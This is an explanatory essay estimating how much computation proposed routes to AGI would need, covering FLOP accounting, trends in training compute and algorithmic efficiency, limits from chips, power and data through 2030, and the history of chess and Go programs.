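# How much computing proposed routes to AGI would need, and whether growth in computing makes costly ones feasible

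## What is counted, and how an estimate becomes a verdict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers have proposed very different ways of building one. Some would copy the computation in a human brain or rerun evolution inside a computer, while others would search through all possible programs or train very large neural networks on human text. Estimates exist of how much computation most of these routes would need, and critics have used such estimates to declare several routes infeasible. The computing that a laboratory can afford has meanwhile grown a great deal, so a verdict that was right when it was made may no longer hold. Checking it requires knowing what the estimate included and what its author meant by "infeasible".

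### The units

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. *Artificial intelligence training computation* (Our World in Data, 2025) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The totals are so large that people write them with an exponent, where 1e26 FLOP means a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e29 is three orders of magnitude more than 1e26.

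FLOP, an amount of computing, is easily confused with FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, which is a speed. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s, and analysts state the capacity of a whole data centre in H100-equivalents. The largest data centre in *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.5e21 FLOP/s. Running at 40% of that speed for ninety days would yield roughly 4.7e27 FLOP. The calculation uses 40% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50% of peak.

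A neural network costs computation in two ways. Training compute is all the FLOP that the developer spends once to produce the model. Running cost (also called inference) is what each use of the finished model takes. For language models a simple rule links both to the size of the model. The model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2 FLOP per parameter. In training there is also a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this costs about twice as much as the forward pass: each layer needs two sets of derivatives, one for its parameters and one for its inputs, and each set takes about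 as much work as the forward pass did. That makes 2 + 4 = 6, and so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 1e12 parameters and 2e13 training tokens would take 1.2e26 FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8e25 FLOP. The dataset *Compute-intensive models* records the same figure from Meta's paper. If a model is trained on the same data more than once, the tokens count on every pass. In a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count.

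Developers often publish neither number, so analysts multiply the number of chips by running time, peak speed per chip and utilisation. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, Epoch AI uses 2,500 days on a chip with a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s and assumes 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1e21 FLOP. Even for models that exist, such estimates could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction for the best-documented ones, and by a factor of 31 for those, like GPT-4, where the estimate rests on second-hand reports. Estimates for a system that nobody has built are unlikely to be more precise.

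A larger model needs more data to make use of its size, so parameters and tokens tend to grow together. Under this rule, training compute then grows with the square of the model's size. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak gives the example of a model 100 times as large, which takes 10,000 times as much compute to train. The compute needed to run a model grows only in proportion to its size. The example model above needs 2e12 FLOP for each token it reads or writes, so the compute used to train it would be enough to process 6e13 tokens.

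A route to AGI can therefore be affordable to train but too expensive to use, or the reverse. As rough cut-offs, Barak proposes that a system that costs more than $100 billion to train may never get built, and that one that costs $1,000 an hour to use is unlikely to replace workers at scale.

### From an estimate to a date

Getting from an estimate to a verdict takes three quantities: the computation that the route requires, the computation that somebody can afford, and the rate at which the second catches up with the first. If growth is steady, the arithmetic is short:

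years = orders of magnitude missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose a route needs 1e30 FLOP and the largest affordable run is 1e27, a gap of three orders of magnitude. (For comparison, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5e26.) If affordable training compute grows fivefold a year, which is close to the measured rate for leading language models, it gains 0.7 of an order of magnitude each year and the gap closes in 4.3 years.

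Better algorithms also close the gap, by lowering the compute required. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. If efficiency triples every year while physical compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the same gap closes in about two and a half years.

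| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Shift in the date if the requirement is off by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.18 | 17 | 5.7 years |
| 5× | 0.70 | 4.3 | 1.4 years |
| 15× | 1.18 | 2.6 | 0.9 years |
| 50× | 1.70 | 1.8 | 0.6 years |

The last column shows why very uncertain estimates can still be useful. When computing grows fast, a tenfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by a year or so. When growth is slow, the same error moves the date much further, and a forecaster who is wrong about the growth rate can miss the date by more than a decade even with a perfect estimate of the requirement.

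The best-known forecast of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, uses the same logic. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, describes its structure as a compute requirement based on 2020 algorithms, a steady fall in that requirement as algorithms improve, and a steady rise in the size of the largest training run. An estimate of "1e30 FLOP" means little unless the reader knows which year's algorithms it assumes.

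Effective compute is a convenient idea, but I would not lean on it too hard.

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain ranging from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold. The threefold figure used above goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. At small scale they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated overall. Most of the rest seems to come from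 changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If so, the fivefold and threefold figures in the example are not independent, because part of the algorithmic gain would stop if training runs stopped growing. All these measurements are of language models, so they don't show that the compute needed to simulate a brain or search through programs falls at the same pace.

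A compute requirement can be an amount that would be enough or an amount that is strictly necessary, and arguments about feasibility often confuse the two. Most estimates are of the first kind. Joe Carlsmith, in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly necessary. But a verdict of "infeasible" requires showing that the amount is necessary. If 1e30 FLOP would be enough and nobody can afford it, that shows only that this particular approach is infeasible for now.

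The compute requirement also depends on how AGI is defined. Barak lists meanings that range from passing exams and a Turing test, through doing the work of an above-average employee in many remote jobs, to large-scale deployment and superintelligence. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to perform a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. A 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth and 3.4 years at fifteenfold.

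Surveys show a far larger spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap reflects the time it takes to deploy a technology, and the wording of the questions also affects the answers, so the gap does not measure a difference in FLOP.

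### Three meanings of "infeasible"

A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve every case of it, however much computation is available. The textbook example is deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. A program may still solve many individual cases of an uncomputable problem or approximate the answer.

A program can solve an intractable problem, but the computation it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps. If computing grows fivefold each year, the largest solvable *n* rises by about 2.3 a year, whether *n* is 50 or 5,000. If the problem took *n*² steps instead, the same growth would multiply the largest solvable *n* by about 2.2 each year.

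Still, a result of this kind describes how the computing needed grows with problem size, usually in the worst case, and doesn't establish how much a given instance needs. Mixed-integer linear programming, which covers many scheduling and planning problems, has no known polynomial-time method. Yet Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of solvers in which the solving time for 62% of the instances in a benchmark fell from over 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds within two decades. Anyone who argues that AGI is impossible because a problem is intractable therefore has to show that AGI requires solving the hard instances, at sizes where the computing needed is prohibitive.

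The remaining meaning is that the route is merely beyond today's budget. This is the only case where growth in computing bears directly on the verdict, and the only one where the gap formula applies. However, the formula does not account for physical limits. In *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) put the limit for the present kind of chip at about 2e38 FLOP a year, because of the heat such chips give off. If computing starts at 1e27 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, the formula puts a route that needs 1e45 FLOP within reach in 26 years. But at the chip limit, the run itself would take five million years. Such a route would need different hardware or a much better algorithm.

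### What a count of FLOP leaves out

Hardware's arithmetic speed has grown much faster than its ability to move data. According to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), peak arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold over twenty years, while the rate at which chips read from memory rose 100-fold and the rate at which they exchange data rose 30-fold. A FLOP count can therefore greatly understate the difficulty of a route that needs little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic.

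The need to move data also limits how large a single training run can be. Erdil (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled three-month runs on the technology of the time. Above about 1e28 FLOP, chips began to lose a significant share of their time to moving data, and above about 1e31 the run became infeasible even at low utilisation. The hypothetical 1e30 run lies between those limits, so a laboratory with enough chips might still need better connections between them.

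That run would also need data, and the FLOP count doesn't show whether enough exists. At the earlier example's ratio of tokens to parameters, 1e30 FLOP would train a model with about 9e13 parameters on about 1.8e15 tokens, over a hundred times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. Barak thought that developers had already used nearly all the available text, and suggested video, images and simulations as further sources.

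FLOP are not all alike, because chips perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. In Epoch AI's averages for hardware in use in 2020, the 16-bit speed was about seven times the 32-bit speed, but Epoch AI's database counts both kinds of operation equally. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) separates "logical compute", the operations a model calls for, from the time, power and hardware needed to deliver them. A count of chips can also understate the growth in usable work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

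The largest omission from estimates of computation is the algorithm. A budget of FLOP is enough only for someone who knows what to compute, and Carlsmith attaches the condition "given the right software" to his estimate for the brain. Training reduces this problem by turning computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, but somebody still has to choose a training method that works. The Biological Anchors framework therefore reserves some probability for the case in which no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas available at the time, so larger computers alone would not help.

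## How fast affordable computing has grown, and what could slow it

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and roughly 10,000-fold over the whole period. The annual figure comes from the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's dashboard, which fits a trend to the five largest models at each date. Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary of its findings gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold a year.

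Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. The cost of a leading training run has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two (3.5 × 1.49) gives growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold. The match is only rough, because the price data start three years later and performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If budgets stopped rising and only the chips improved, a 1,000-fold gap would take 17 years to close instead of about four.

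### The largest known run

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has held the record for the largest publicly estimated training run, at about 5e26 FLOP, for a surprisingly long time. It already held the record in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question on whether anyone will reach 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary still lists it as the largest. At fivefold annual growth, a record of 5e26 in mid-2025 would reach about 5e27 by the end of 2026.

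Larger runs may well exist, since developers publish little. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You writes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. When a company discloses neither a model's size nor the chips used to train it, analysts estimate its training compute from indirect evidence. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to derive a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. The conversion uses the price of chip time. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours, which yield about 2e25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

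Epoch AI had even less evidence for Claude Opus 4, so it reasoned from a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which probably took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP to train. Opus 4 is larger and newer, so it probably took between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP. Epoch AI labels its central estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP "speculative".

Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model (training it further, much of it by trial and error on tasks, after the first pass over a mass of text). *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any other model, yet did not seem markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Final training runs also use only a small part of a laboratory's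 computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest.

A laboratory could use more computing for a training run than any has chosen to use so far. The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, which has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could repeat Grok 4's training about nine times in ninety days at 40% utilisation.

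Budgets are still growing too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. With chips improving at 49% a year, computing would grow roughly 6-fold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because laboratories rent much of their capacity and the hourly rental price of chips rose by about 30% in early 2026.

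### What better algorithms add

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 9% to sixtyfold. Some of that spread comes from uncertainty, but much of it comes from measuring different things.

Anson Ho was first author on the paper behind the usual threefold figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he now gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The new guess includes post-training, which the older figure left out. Ho acknowledges that his earlier method treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

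*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes another approach, putting models on a common scale of capability. Models of one family, such as Meta's Llama, share much the same methods, so comparing them shows how much capability rises with compute alone. Call that slope *k*, and call the yearly rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute Δb. The reported results then fit a simple relation:

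yearly gain in efficiency = e^(Δb/k)

For the first Llama family, *k* is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, which gives a gain of about fivefold. Because *k* is in an exponent, small errors in it change the gain a lot. If *k* were 0.12 and Δb stayed the same, the gain would be twelvefold.

The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, which kept 97% of the capability of the model it copied while using 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Nobody has built an AGI that a developer could copy, so the sixtyfold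 figure is a poor guide to when the first one becomes affordable.

The sharpest challenge to all these numbers is the work of Gundlach and colleagues, already mentioned for its finding that most of the gain appears only in large runs. Their revised paper shows how this could happen. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters, along with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them, and fitted a power law to each. In such a law, the error above an unavoidable minimum falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is training compute. The transformer has the larger exponent α. If one sets the two errors equal and solves for the compute, the result is:

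factor of compute saved by the transformer ∝ C^(α_transformer / α_LSTM − 1)

The saving therefore grows with the size of the run. It was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. At the 1.3e22 FLOP of a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated saving is 352-fold, even for transformers with the poor balance of parameters and data that was then usual. Correcting that balance with the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 multiplies the saving by 3.7. Improvements that help equally at all sizes multiply it by only 2.6. Together these account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Little of this gain would have appeared if training runs had not grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the factor of 2.6, which does not depend on size, into a yearly rate of 9%.

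The rate of efficiency growth depends on the baseline, which makes it hard to give a single rate. In a series of ever larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. The growth relative to the LSTM requires only larger training runs and no new ideas.

Ho points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 1e17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out post-training and better data, and data may be the larger omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 1e19 FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes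 cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two factors would give. They warn that runs this small miss much of what model research is for, such as keeping very large runs stable.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Changes that help equally at every size, 2012–2023 | 1.09× |
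| Patel and Han | Data and model recipes in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction along the growth of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Fit to published language models, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability scale, two Llama families | 4–5× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's guess for all training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) |
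| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 60× |

For language models whose training runs keep growing, a threefold gain each year is still a defensible middle figure. If the runs stopped growing, the gain would probably fall, though perhaps not to 9%. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data and post-training than by bigger runs. Forecasters in 2020 generally assumed slower gains, so they predicted later dates.

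### Money and chips

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. These are tentative estimates from Epoch AI's May 2026 article on how much room the leading laboratories have left. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15–20% of the capacity that was running.

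They have been able to grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output, and a share cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI's illustration starts the top two laboratories at 20% and lets their computing grow fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold:

share after *n* years = 20% × (4/3)ⁿ

The two laboratories' share of the world's stock doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The latest data suggest the limit could come sooner. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world's stock also grew 2.5-fold a year while the two laboratories' computing power grew fourfold, they would own all of it in under three and a half years. Other developers want chips too, so the laboratories' growth would have to slow before then.

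From then on, the laboratories' computing could grow only as fast as chip production. Keeping up fourfold annual growth would require capital spending on AI to rise about 2.7-fold a year, because better chips contribute only a factor of 1.49 a year. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and took most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and grew at that rate, it would be about $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of today's world economy. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

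Otherwise, it predicts that growth will slow but not stop. Even constant spending buys more computing each year. Epoch AI expected the world's stock to roughly triple again in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million H100-equivalents, 40 million of them new. If spending then stayed flat and chips kept improving by 49% a year, the stock would still exceed 300 million by the end of 2029, ignoring chips that wear out.

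Growth in computing also depends on how many chips factories can deliver. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that the tightest constraints in 2024 were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory itself. The supply of silicon wafers mattered less, since the two million H100s expected that year needed only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the company that makes them. Better designs ease some of these constraints by providing more computing capacity per chip. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing capacity it shipped doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

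There are hints that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI finds the apparent slowdown statistically insignificant and suggests that it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

### Electric power

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. In 2024, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers would halve the energy per operation, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would grow about 200-fold, to some 6 gigawatts.

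That is a lot for one customer, though only about 0.5% of the generating capacity of the United States. Paying for the power looks manageable, since Epoch AI estimated that it would add about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030 even if developers had to fund the power plants themselves. Connecting to the grid is harder. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten, and in 2024 a new plant waited five years on average to join the American grid. The American grid matters most because 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

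Since then, developers have found power faster than one would expect given these obstacles. OpenAI's power capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. Companies can now build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. If OpenAI's forecast is right, it will have more than enough power for a run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, but that power will be spread over many sites and uses.

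### Training data

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, about 30 times as much as the largest known training sets of 2024. Parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so 30 times the data supports 30 times the parameters and 900 times the compute. Web text could therefore support training runs of up to about 8e28 FLOP.

This calculation assumes about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed training budget. Developers often use far more, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same 500 trillion tokens would be enough for a model a tenth the size, which would take a tenth of the training compute, about 8e27 FLOP. Patel and Han put some leading models at up to 100 times the optimal ratio. At that ratio, the whole web would be enough for only about 8e26 FLOP of training,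 not much more than Grok 4 used.

Images, video and sound might triple the supply. Epoch AI estimated the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, allowing for repeated passes over the data and doubts about its quality. That range is too wide to be a useful constraint. Much now depends on data that models generate, including their attempts at tasks during post-training. Whether such data can replace fresh text is a crucial question, according to Patel and Han, who did not test it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks for strong data limits and concludes that they would slow progress but not stop it. That seems the more likely outcome for language models, but there is little evidence.

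### The length of training runs

Part of the fivefold growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This cannot continue for long, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a fixed date and starts training L years before it. A longer run allows more computing, but its algorithms and chips are L years old by the end. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the useful compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold and chips 1.35-fold a year, *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the best length is under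 five months.

On the current trend, leading training runs reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but that would require more money and power.

### What is possible by 2030

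In 2024 Epoch AI considered these limits together and concluded that training compute could probably keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, when the largest run would use about 2e29 FLOP. It expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several sites |
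| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP | Text, images, video and sound |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP | Chip networks of the kind in use in 2024 |

Two years on, the projection looks attainable, though physical inputs have kept pace with it better than actual training runs have. From Grok 4 in mid-2025, growth of only threefold a year would reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030. If no larger run takes place by the end of 2026, the required rate from then on is about 4.5-fold a year. A run of 2e29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. That equals all the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025, but it would be about 6% of the stock in 2029 even if spending stayed flat. Epoch AI again judged the trends feasible in its 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, and named investor sentiment, regulation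 and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. Its May 2026 article is more pessimistic about the years after 2030.

Planned data centres give a firmer lower figure. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A nine-month training run there at 40% utilisation would use about 3.5e28 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2e25 FLOP per run, that is about 4e28 FLOP in nine months. So if the largest training run in 2030 uses less than 3e28 FLOP, it will more likely be because developers chose to use their chips for something else than because they had too few.

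At the other end, 1e30 FLOP would occupy about 100 million H100-equivalents for nine months. The chip industry would probably have to keep growing about 2.5-fold a year for one laboratory to have that many to spare. At that rate, capital spending would reach nearly $5 trillion in 2029.

The cases that follow use 5e26 FLOP for the largest known run and 3e28 to 1e30 FLOP for the largest run in 2030, with 2e29 near the middle. These are physical FLOP, so they don't include gains from better algorithms. For routes that resemble language-model training, four more years of such gains could have the same effect as multiplying computing by about 6 at the rate Patel and Han measured in small runs, or by about 80 if efficiency triples each year.

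## Chess, Go and neural networks: methods once judged too expensive

Researchers described several methods decades before computers were powerful enough to run them, and some later succeeded. Supporters of scaling cite this history as evidence that routes to AGI that need too much computing today will also become feasible. Chess, Go and neural networks are good tests of that claim because researchers can work out how much of each success came from faster computers and how much from better algorithms.

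### Chess

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives the best-known estimate of the computing needed for perfect chess. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. Over a game of 40 moves by each side, this makes 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, variations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million variations per second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This understates the time, which works out to about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

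Shannon concluded only that perfect play was impractical. He wanted a program that played well, which it could do by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on).

Even so, he doubted that brute force would get very far. A program that examined every line three moves deep for each side would have to evaluate about 10⁹ positions. At a microsecond each, which he called very optimistic, it would take more than 16 minutes per move. It would also play badly, because it would stop after exactly three moves even in the middle of an exchange of queens. In an experiment Shannon cites, a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon therefore preferred a selective program, which would follow the forceful moves until the position was calm and ignore most of the rest.

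Most early programmers agreed with him, and selective programs were the most popular kind until the 1970s, when faster computers and more efficient search made exhaustive ones stronger, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later designed the chips for IBM's Deep Blue, describes the change in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). Chess 4.x, an exhaustive program from Northwestern University, played like a typical tournament amateur, with a rating of 1400 to 1600. When its programmers moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000. In later measurements, searching one ply deeper (one more move by one side) added 200 to 300 rating points.

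Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Its 480 chess chips examined an average of 126 million positions per second in the match's longer searches, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). In a three-minute search, the machine typically looked about 12 plies ahead in every line and much further in forcing ones.

Deep Blue could look so far ahead only because of alpha-beta pruning. The program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. This never changes the final choice, but in the best case it cuts the number of positions from *bᵈ* to about *b^(d/2)*, where *b* is the number of legal moves and *d* the depth in plies. With 38 moves per position, a 12-ply search shrinks from about 10¹⁹ positions to about 4 billion. At Deep Blue's speed, the full search would take 2,300 years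 and the pruned search half a minute. The machine Shannon imagined, which examined a million positions per second, would have needed a little over an hour for the pruned search. Real computers in 1950 were far slower than that, so hardware contributed much more than the factor of 126 between the two machines, but no plausible hardware would have made up for a lack of pruning.

The evaluation function, the formula that scores positions, also mattered. An earlier Deep Blue with 216 chips lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996. The team then more than doubled the chip count, but it considered the search good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that chess programs gained 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing. On that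 trend, doubling the speed would add about 70 points. Six games are too few to tell how much the better evaluation added.

Thompson, Ge and Manso also found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. This probably overstates the effect of hardware, because algorithms improved over the same years and a regression on computing alone picks up part of their effect. They cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single PC from 1994. Deep Blue needed its 480 chips in 1997 because its designers had weaker algorithms.

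### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points and try to surround territory. A player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn. Hsu rounds this to ten times as many as in chess. A 12-ply search with alpha-beta pruning therefore requires about 10⁶ times as much computation as in chess, so a search that took Deep Blue half a minute in chess would take it about a year in Go.

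Evaluating a Go position was even harder. Counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning at chess, but a stone in Go is worth something only if the opponent cannot capture it. Checking this for one group of stones could take a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions, and a board often has more than ten such groups, which affect one another.

The astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go (*To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*). It took 19 years. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hsu predicted a champion-level machine within ten years and planned to build it with the brute-force method that had worked for chess. He expected better chips, hundreds of copies of them and another decade of hardware progress to each multiply speed by about 100, making the machine a million times as fast as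 Deep Blue. A champion-level machine did arrive within the decade, but it used a different method. A critic writing at the time of Hsu's prediction, in Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, had already called Monte Carlo search more promising.

Go programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. The program plays many games from the current position to the end, partly at random, and uses the results to decide which moves to explore further, rather than examining every line to a fixed depth. A finished game is easy to score, so the program needs no formula for scoring unfinished ones. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that programs using the method came close to the best professionals on a small 9×9 board and were decent opponents for experienced players on the full board.

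AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, combined this search with two neural networks. One had learned from human games which moves were worth considering. The other was trained on games AlphaGo played against itself and estimated who was winning. It served as the evaluation function that nobody had managed to write by hand. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in 2016.

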